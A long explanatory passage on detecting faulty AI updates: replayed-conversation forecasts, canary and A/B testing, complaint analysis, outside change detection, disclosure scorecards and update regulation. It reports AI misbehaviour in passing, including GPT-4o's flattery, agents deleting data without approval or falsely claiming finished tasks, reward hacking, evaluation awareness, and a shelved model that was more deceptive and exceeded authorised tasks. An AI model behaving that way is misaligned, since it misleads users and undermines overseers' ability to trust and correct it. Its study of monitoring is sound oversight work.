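To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that only the simulated conditions differed from real use. Most of the largest errors remained. If the conditions had been perfectly realistic, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the live product's, which they have since fixed. A change in the code around the model can therefore make this kind of forecast fail, just as it can a deployed system.

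A simulation can catch such faults if it runs through realistic software. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. Running 100 of them takes less than ten minutes. The tests exposed regressions in behaviour, failed tool calls and a serving configuration that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Nubank still relies on results from real customers for its release decisions.

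### What a replay leaves out

Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply per conversation, and all earlier replies come from the old model. This matters for a fault that builds up gradually. If the old version answered candidly for nine turns and the new one writes only the tenth, the conversation the new version responds to contains none of its own flattery. The simulation also leaves out the user's reaction to the new reply. Preliminary trials with several simulated turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but a fault like GPT-4o's would be a harder test of the single-reply method.

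Tools are a bigger obstacle, because an agent's next step may depend on files, websites and accounts that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team instead had another language model write the tools' responses. Using 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff, the team gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without these aids, the rate was 11.6 percent.

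OpenAI used this approach on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But the simulation looked somewhat less like real work than before. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. The judge misclassified Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6 percent of the time.

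The comparison with the original sessions is imperfect because several other models produced those sessions, and Astra may simply mention tests more often than those models do. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither Astra nor Sol mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra's stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain its improvement, but unstated awareness could still have contributed.

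Old conversations also provide little evidence about uses that do not exist yet. A new tool, a product change or a world event can alter what people ask, and people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked of its predecessor. Even without a new model, behaviour varied considerably. For a typical category, the rate changed more from week to week within one release than between releases, although system prompt updates may have caused some of that variation. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

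Some faults never appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so it could not have found a regression that appeared only in that traffic. The grader also needs to read the model's reasoning to tell some kinds of deception from mistakes, and it will miss more of that deception if future models hide their reasoning or skip parts of it.

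### Public conversations for outside auditors

An independent auditor cannot normally replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

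*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too rough to set a precise limit, but it can separate common faults from rare ones. On WildChat data, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, although the conversations were well over a year older than the model.

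Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. In the companion study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it expressed doubt.

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers by how often GPT-5.4 found something wrong with their replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical. This may mean that everyday chats provide some evidence about serious risks, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures. GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI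 model.

The public data worked worst for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent work, such as claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. To audit an agent, outsiders would need public records of long sessions with tools. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to check such records against their private traffic.

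## How bad updates are found once users have them

Replayed conversations are always old, so an operator has to give an update to some current users to learn how it affects them. A/B tests and canary releases limit how many people get the update at first, and production monitoring then tracks the deployed system.

### What each check measures

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so the two groups are otherwise alike. If their ratings or return visits differ by more than chance would explain, the update is the likely cause. This is an advantage over user complaints, which may have many causes. But the result is an average, covers only what the operator chose to record, and doesn't show what happens after the trial ends.

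GPT-4o's flattery showed that users' approval of a reply is a poor measure of whether it helps them. A user who is told that her weak business plan is brilliant may give the reply a thumbs-up within seconds. If she quits her job two months later to pursue the plan, the trial will be over, and the operator will probably have no record linking her loss to the update.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose an update raises approval by 1 point among 99 percent of users and lowers it by 30 points among the other 1 percent. Overall approval still rises:

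0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.69 points.

With 100,000 users on each version, about 1,000 on each would belong to the harmed group, easily enough to reveal a 30-point fall. But the operator would have to know which users to analyze separately. Account records may show a user's country or subscription, but they rarely show that someone is in a mental health crisis.

A canary release works best for faults that are obvious in a small sample, such as crashes and error messages. Suppose the canary handles 10,000 requests a day, a fault spoils 0.8 percent of the answers, and users rate one answer in a hundred. On average, users rate less than one of the 80 spoiled answers. If 20 of the day's 100 ratings are normally thumbs-down, that count varies by about four by chance, so the fault would not be noticeable in one day's ratings.

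Some faults also develop after a canary would normally have ended. Claude's misrouting, for example, spread more than three weeks after it began. The fault that deleted Claude Code's reasoning occurred only in sessions that had been idle, so a brief canary would have contained few cases.

Production monitoring covers all traffic, but it has no group on the old version for comparison and can track the wrong quantity. In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's Codex complained that tasks were taking much longer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, and his team, reports that OpenAI's latency figures had improved. In some of the sessions users reported, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so a task could be slow even if each request was fast.

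The same team looked for hidden faults by predicting hourly user retention from the model, software version, hardware, time of day and other details of each request. Evaluations had shown slightly worse performance on some older hardware. The retention analysis gave this some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. Retention can help find faults that drive people away, but with GPT-4o it made a fault look like an improvement.

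### How long the main incidents lasted

Most of the dates below come from the operators' own accounts. The GPT-5.5 dates come from a secondary source, Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. Where an operator did not record who reported the fault, the last column names the people who first encountered it in use.

| Incident | Introduced | Fixed | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gibberish | 20 February 2024 | 21 February 2024 | Users |
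| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 (partly) | Some testers felt uneasy before launch, then users complained |
| Grok on "white genocide" | 14 May 2025 | Same day | Users on X |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Users on X |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | Users |
| Claude: corrupted tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | Users |
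| Claude: missing top token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Users |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | Users |
| Claude Code: word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex: two bugs | About 13 May 2026 | 16 May 2026 | Users |

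The faults that ended within a day were recognisable from a single reply. When Grok praised Hitler, users could tell something was wrong without comparing it to an earlier version, and its replies on X were public. In most of the faults that lasted for weeks, the answers still made sense. A programmer whose assistant chose an odd tool could not tell whether the system had changed or the task was hard.

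Complaints are also less likely to reveal a fault that affects few requests. Suppose an operator normally receives 400 complaints a day about poor answers, and a faulty answer is ten times as likely as a normal one to lead to a complaint. A fault in 0.8 percent of answers would then add about 29 complaints a day (400 × 9 × 0.008), not much more than the chance variation of about 20, while a fault in 16 percent would add 576. This may be why Anthropic saw a clear jump in complaints only on 29 August, when the misrouting began to spread.

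After noticing a fault, the operator still has to find the cause and decide what to do, which adds to the delay. Claude Code's lower effort setting lasted the longest of all, at 34 days, even though Anthropic knew what it had changed and had heard the complaints. Better monitoring would not have shortened that delay much.

### What complaints are worth as evidence

Willison (2026) noted that two months of user complaints about Claude Code turned out to be "grounded in real problems". Operators' own measurements had been slower to show these problems.

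The Codex complaints of autumn 2025 had a less tidy explanation. They increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September, although neither OpenAI's main product metrics nor its staff's own use showed an immediate problem. A dedicated group spent a week testing one hypothesis after another, and other engineers sorted more than 100 reports a day. They found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but they did find several smaller ones:

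- A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made it switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.
- Codex replaces a long conversation with a summary when it runs out of room, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary. More sessions were reaching that point.
- When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could go wrong if something interrupted it in between.

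Users were connecting more outside tools, which made their setups more complex, so some may have had worse results because their own use had changed. OpenAI was investigating its own product, but the detail it published makes a blanket denial seem unlikely. It also ruled out some possible causes, including two stray newline characters in the text sent to the model and two months of prompt changes.

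With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, confirmed faults and unexplained complaints overlapped. The programmer Armin Ronacher let it work on a new version of the Python language for 35 hours. It used about 4 billion tokens and produced what he called "absolutely nothing of value". He later had the same problems in ordinary programming, which he was not used to with earlier OpenAI models. A new model can differ from its predecessor without being broken, so his experience alone is not enough to tell whether the problems were a trait of Astra or came from a fault in the software around it.

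On 12 September, Sottiaux announced that his team had found and fixed several faults, according to 财闻's Chinese-language report *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Some skills (reusable instructions) written for earlier models were activating too often or could stop Astra from checking its work. An optional context-management experiment could make Astra stop early or answer old messages, and had affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some misconfigured servers had also measurably lowered quality for a small share of traffic.

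Another Chinese report, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), describes continued complaints after an update on 15 September, which users said had eased some of the problems but not all. Many Chinese-speaking users believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. They could test this with a web page that asks the model for random numbers, because each model tends to pick numbers in a recognisable pattern. Sottiaux did not list such rerouting among the faults, and complaints of this kind are too weak to establish it. 快科技 notes that users make them within days of almost every launch.

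Because users complain so regularly, a vague complaint is weak evidence that an update is faulty. If "it got dumber" follows 90 percent of faulty updates and 60 percent of sound ones, hearing it multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.5. A report of Thai characters in an English answer is much rarer and can be much stronger evidence. If such reports follow 20 percent of faulty updates and 0.1 percent of sound ones, receiving one multiplies the odds by 200.

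Operators can learn more from complaints by recording where each one came from. After OpenAI revised its feedback command, engineers could trace a Codex conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. Anthropic said users made it possible to find the Claude Code faults by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples.

### How outsiders detect unannounced changes

Outsiders do not have the operator's logs, but they can send a model the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so outsiders need a statistical test to tell whether the model has changed.

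Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared three such tests in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or removing weights. The simplest test measures changes in accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

A test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin compares whole replies. It collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts from each version, measures how similar the replies are token by token, and calculates

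D = similarity within old + similarity within new − 2 × similarity between old and new.

D is close to zero if the versions behave identically, and it rises if replies from the same version resemble each other more than they resemble the other version's replies.

In their own test, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over several requests, then take the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages across tokens. To estimate how large a difference chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle the old and new samples together and split them at random.

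| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of whole replies | 0.670 | $146 |
| Probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The AUC is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The algebra questions rank the two models wrongly about one time in eight, the comparison of replies one time in three, and the probability test one time in twelve. The confidence intervals of the probability test and the algebra questions overlap, so the probability test's clearer advantage is its lower cost.

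This benchmark was designed to contain small changes, so the comparison of replies might do better on the larger ones that many users care about. When Chauvin and colleagues removed weights at random or by size, the probability test reliably detected the change once about 0.1 percent of the weights were gone. The algebra questions reliably detected it at about 6 percent, and the comparison of replies at about half. All three tests did poorly at detecting LoRA fine-tuning.

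The costs assume one round of prompts an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test used ten samples per prompt from each version, so collecting enough samples from a new version would take about ten hours. A monitor that ran a separate test every ten hours with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 44 false alarms a year for each model. An auditor who follows hundreds of models needs a much stricter threshold and will therefore miss more small changes.

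The probability test also needs token probabilities, which most operators withhold. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. Chauvin and colleagues still monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found signs of change at many of them. For example, they identified 11 likely changes across 71 endpoints at the hosting company Chutes and nine across 14 at Fireworks.

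#### Using near-ties

A later method works from the output text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice. If one token's score exceeds the other's by δ, its probability at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ / T)).

When the two tokens' scores are tied, p is 50 percent. If an update moves the scores apart by just 0.01, p rises to only 50.25 percent at a temperature of 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 percent, and a prompt that used to give two different answers now gives one. An ordinary prompt wouldn't reveal this change, because if one token already leads by 2, it is chosen practically every time at that temperature, both before and after the update.

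An outsider can find border inputs by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that give more than one answer. Finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs tested. The outsider later samples those prompts again and checks whether the mix of answers has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints covering 78 models from 34 providers, and easily found border inputs for most of them. On their benchmark of small changes, the method performed about as well as tests that use token probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. A thirtieth of the text-only costs in the table would be about $5 to $11 a year.

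#### What these tests would have missed

A change that these tests detect may be an improvement, and none of the tests identifies the component responsible. They also find a fault only if their requests reach the faulty part of the system. When 0.8 percent of Claude requests went to the wrong servers, an outsider sending ten independent requests had a 92 percent chance of missing those servers. The Claude Code faults did not affect the API, and Grok's altered instructions applied to its bot on X. Cheap API monitoring is valuable to companies that build on APIs, but it would have caught few of the incidents in the first table.

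### What operators disclose

Outsiders would have less to work out for themselves if operators documented their changes. The Silent Updates Scorecard, by Abraham and Bucknall, measures how fully nine model developers and seven hosting companies do so. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety evaluations and released versions.

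The nine developers scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Eight of the nine publish release notes, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. Seven publish numerical safety results, and six compare those results between versions.

None of the nine lets an outsider confirm which published evaluation describes the model version that wrote a given API answer. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which snapshot produced the results.

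Anthropic came closest, by stating that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even when an API returns an exact version name, the customer has to trust that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones the operator tested.

Identifying a version is technically easier than this might suggest. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a hash of its contents, so customers can check that they are using exactly the same files as before. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

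Contracts can also obstruct outside testing. Six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in a way that might cover benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it, even though Cohere had the highest score as a percentage of the points available to it.

One person scored all the companies and a co-author audited the evidence, so another rater might have given somewhat different totals. The scorecard also measures only what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still test its updates well, but outsiders have little way to find out.

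### What a rollback cannot undo

Since no test before release catches everything, there is a good case for releasing an update gradually, watching it and rolling it back if necessary. Real users supply variety that test sets lack, and delaying an update that repairs a fault leaves users with the fault for longer. Gradual release can also greatly reduce harm. Suppose an update makes one conversation in 100,000 go seriously wrong, and the system handles 100 million conversations a day. Releasing it to everyone for five days causes 5,000 such cases, while a one-day canary release to 1 percent of traffic causes ten.

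Those ten cases are hard to find. If an automatic monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the canary's million conversations, staff have to pick out the ten real cases from about 1,000 false alarms. A canary therefore limits rare harms more reliably than it reveals them, and an operator that sees nothing wrong will release the update to everyone.

A rollback repairs some harms more fully than others. Anthropic could compensate Claude Code subscribers for wasted usage by resetting their limits. But restoring an earlier model does not recover a file that Codex deleted before being interrupted, or reverse a decision a user made on flattering advice from ChatGPT. Faulty output can also outlast the version that produced it, as OpenAI found when replies full of references to goblins ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5.

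Releasing an update and watching for problems is a reasonable way to handle faults that are visible, frequent and easy to fix, such as slow replies or clumsy formatting. It is much harder to justify as the main protection against harm that is rare, delayed or permanent. An operator that expects such harm needs evidence before release, or limits on what the new version can do, such as requiring confirmation before an agent deletes anything.

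## What regulation asks of updates, and how far evaluations can support it

A law that requires evidence before release has to define which changes count as a release. Counting only new models would miss most of the failures described so far, while counting every edit would mean an operator needed permission to correct a typo in its system prompt. Existing laws mostly base this definition on how much a change affects what the law protects, which is quite different from one law to another.

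### Which changes trigger new duties

#### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help to diagnose patients. Before selling one, the provider completes a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with those requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose.

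Many updates fall below that threshold. As long as the system still meets the requirements, a provider can retrain it, recalibrate it, or make it less accurate for one group of people without a new assessment. But users may have to relearn when to trust it.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

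#### General-purpose models in the EU

A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, but the model behind it falls under separate rules. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

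The most capable models carry extra duties because of their "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The Code gives several examples:

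- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting change materially, perhaps because of further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People start to use the model differently, or build it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, causes a serious incident or a near miss.
- New findings cast doubt on the evaluations themselves.

A report can therefore go out of date although nobody has touched the model, for instance if researchers show that it recognises the tests.

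When a deliberate change to a model requires an updated report, the developer must finish that report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse any earlier assessments that still apply. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have stayed the same or another exception applies. Between full assessments, it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at points it chooses and justifies.

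#### California and New York

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that state and international rules are converging on published safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they manage severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one example. It also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute does not define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each company therefore sets its own threshold, and the state can fine it if it does not follow its framework.

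The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One of those choices could be which definition of "substantially modified" the state accepts as reasonable.

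New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could still override both laws. A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

#### Change control plans for medical devices

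The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for updates in advance. A manufacturer submits its device with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the manufacturer will carry out, test and monitor them. It can then release changes that follow the plan without going back to the agency. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. Acceptable changes include retraining, support for new scanners and a slight extension of the intended use, such as an added group of patients. A change that introduces new risks or a new intended use still needs an ordinary review.

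González and colleagues point out that the rules do not define what counts as better or worse performance. They want manufacturers to settle this in advance, including what happens when a new version improves results for some patients and worsens them for others, a difference that an average score would hide.

Approving a plan also means approving a procedure, and the same procedure can produce both good and bad models. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained nine language models to detect invented answers, using four amounts of training data, and repeated each of the 36 setups 59 times. In one setup, most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required score, and several did little better than guessing. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines things like the order of the training examples. A manufacturer that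 tested a single run of this setup would have had about an 80 percent chance of passing, but roughly one in five of its later retrainings would have failed.

Choi and colleagues propose that a model's documentation state the pass mark, the tolerated failure rate, who chose them and how many training runs missed the mark. The publisher, the company deploying the model or a regulator could make those choices. By the calculation used earlier for leakage, 59 passes in 59 runs would rule out a failure rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. A developer could afford to train a small classifier 59 times but not to repeat a frontier model's post-training that often, so a frontier developer would have to rely mainly on testing each new version.

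#### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and what a company needs before release:

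| Proposal | Who tests | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, with a power to block release |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act also called for ongoing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

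The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover how the proposals treat modified models. This question matters most for the MONITOR Act, whose approval requirement needs a definition of a new model. A broad definition would make ordinary updates wait for approval, while under a narrow one a company could get a model approved in January and serve a substantially different system by June. Evaluators based inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would be better placed to notice such changes, although most of that bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

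#### One line in a system prompt

Suppose the operator of a popular chatbot adds one line to its system prompt: "Be encouraging about the user's plans." The table shows what each regime would probably require.

| Regime | Consequence of the new line |
|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | None for a general chatbot. A hiring tool would need a new assessment if the line affected compliance and the original assessment had not foreseen it. |
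| EU Code of Practice | Probably no immediate duty. The prompt belongs in the Model Report, so the new line should appear in the next update. |
| California's SB 53 | None, unless the company's own framework treats such edits as substantial modifications. |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably the same as in California, from January 2027. |
| FDA change control plan | None, unless the chatbot is a medical device. If it is, the manufacturer could make the change without a new review only if its plan covered prompt edits of this kind. |
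| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Depends on how the final text defines a modified model. |

An operator could therefore make a chatbot more flattering to hundreds of millions of people without a clear legal duty to test the change first.

Now suppose the line is "The user is a verified security researcher, so answer in full." It is about as short, but it could lead the model to help criminals break into computers. If it undermined the developer's case that the risk of cyberattacks was acceptable, the Code would require a full assessment before release. There is some room to argue that the Code doesn't apply, since it covers models and not the systems built on them, and a prompt edit does not change the weights. But the Code also includes an instruction to consider the surrounding software, and it lists access to new tools among its examples of material change.

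Judging a change by its effect makes more sense than judging it by its length, but the operator then has to test a change to find out whether the law requires testing it. Anthropic tested its word limits for Claude Code for several weeks and found no regression, so a rule based on effects would have required nothing further, and the limits would still have gone live.

### The argument against relying on evaluations

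Critics of evaluation-based rules can argue that a pass does not show that the system in use is safe, because the rules rely on tests of one version of a model and the operator then changes the system. They can add that the tests miss serious changes.

#### Whether the rules rest on one version

On paper, the EU's rules require much more than a single test. The Code requires monitoring after release, lighter evaluations throughout a model's lifecycle, and a new report when the justification in the old one no longer holds. The criticism that regulation relies on a single test fits California's law better, because a transparency report describes a model at deployment and the company decides when a new report is needed.

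In practice, the difference is smaller, because no major provider lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one a published evaluation describes. A regulator with an accurate, up-to-date report could still be unable to tell from public information whether the report applies to today's system.

#### Whether later changes matter

Frontier laws focus on severe harms, and most changes operators make to their systems after testing have little to do with those. Adding an instruction to be encouraging, for example, doesn't give a model new knowledge of chemistry. Whether a model can cause severe harm depends heavily on its capabilities, which a small update often leaves about the same.

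Small updates can do more damage to safeguards, since quantisation or fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and a faulty change can break a filter.

How much this matters depends on why the developer considers the model safe. If the model cannot give useful help with building a weapon, an update that weakens its refusals adds little to that risk. If it can, and a filter is the main thing keeping users from getting that help, a faulty update to the filter could be disastrous. The criticism grows stronger as models become more capable, because developers have to rely less on what a model cannot do and more on safeguards that a small update can break.

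#### Whether tests miss serious changes

Most known failures concern the quality or manner of answers. Of the eleven dated incidents listed earlier, eight made answers worse or unreadable, and three changed a chatbot's tone or opinions. None of them shows that a test for dangerous capabilities missed a dangerous change, so critics who cite GPT-4o's flattery as evidence against tests for biological weapons capabilities are claiming more than the evidence supports.

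The lack of such cases is only mildly reassuring. Those eleven incidents became known mostly because ordinary users noticed something wrong and complained. Few users ask how to make a nerve agent, and someone who wanted the answer and got it would have no reason to report it.

"Catastrophic" is also a narrower category than "serious". A chatbot that encourages a person's delusions can do grave harm that falls far below California's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. There is quite good evidence that tests can miss harms of this kind.

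Evaluations sometimes stop a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

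The stopped release of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that tests can find an important fault, and that a company will sometimes accept a delay because of one. OpenAI had not always done so. In April 2025, it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. But OpenAI itself set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra and decided what to do when the model fell short. One stopped release also doesn't show how many faulty ones got through.

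#### What follows from the argument

The statistical limits described earlier mean that passing an evaluation can't prove a system is safe. But regulators seldom have proof of safety for anything, and an imperfect test can still be useful. If a test catches half of all dangerous updates and the operator withholds those, half as many reach the public.

That benefit disappears if a pass leads people to drop other protections. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 updates are dangerous. Without a test, close monitoring after release catches eight of them before they do harm, and two slip through. A new test stops five before release, but the operator relaxes its monitoring of updates that pass and catches only two of the other five. Three slip through, one more than before. Evaluations therefore support a rule that blocks release after a failure better than one that ends scrutiny or shields the company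 from lawsuits after a pass.

### What a company's own assessment can establish

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on their safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have produced much the same report had the risk been higher, the report is weak evidence that the risk is low.

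The review also shows the value of access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator relying on the published version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

An argument based on a model's limited capabilities can still hold after an update that changes the model's tone, but not after one that makes it substantially more capable, even if the update passes every alignment test. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. METR's conclusion rests on limited capabilities, so a material gain in relevant capabilities should be one of those conditions.

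### What it would cost to retest every change

A regulator could try to close these gaps by requiring a full assessment after every update. Medicine had a similar requirement until recently. Manufacturers in the United States and the EU needed a new approval to update an AI device, and González and colleagues report that the process was slow and expensive, updates were rare, and obsolete systems stayed in use for too long. Only 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data, though this may be partly because many of the devices were still fairly new. In July 2023, only seven of 35 European certification bodies were offering audits within a year.

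Retesting also delays repairs. If a fault harms 1,000 users a day and a full assessment takes ten days, waiting harms 10,000 more users. If one repair in 50 introduces an equally bad fault that lasts five days, releasing the repair immediately harms an average of 100 users (5,000 ÷ 50). Releasing first is clearly better here, but it might not be if a bad repair could disable a safeguard against mass harm.

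A rule that required an assessment before every change would also apply to rollbacks. Under such a rule, xAI could not have removed the restored instructions from Grok's prompt until somebody had assessed the system without them. Exempting a return to a version that has already passed is sensible in an emergency, but other components may have changed in the meantime, so the old version may end up in a combination that nobody has tested. Repairs can also go wrong, as when Anthropic's fix to its sampling code exposed a second error. A practical rule would let operators repair or roll back immediately, then require them to report the change and test it within a few days.

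### The remedies and their critics

#### Claims limited to what a test can show

A developer could publish narrower conclusions, for example by replacing "the model refuses harmful requests" with "this snapshot, with this system prompt, refused all 520 requests in this set, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57 percent on similar requests". Readers could then see which updates would make the claim obsolete. Regulators could enforce this standard fairly easily, because they would be checking a statement against its evidence. SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

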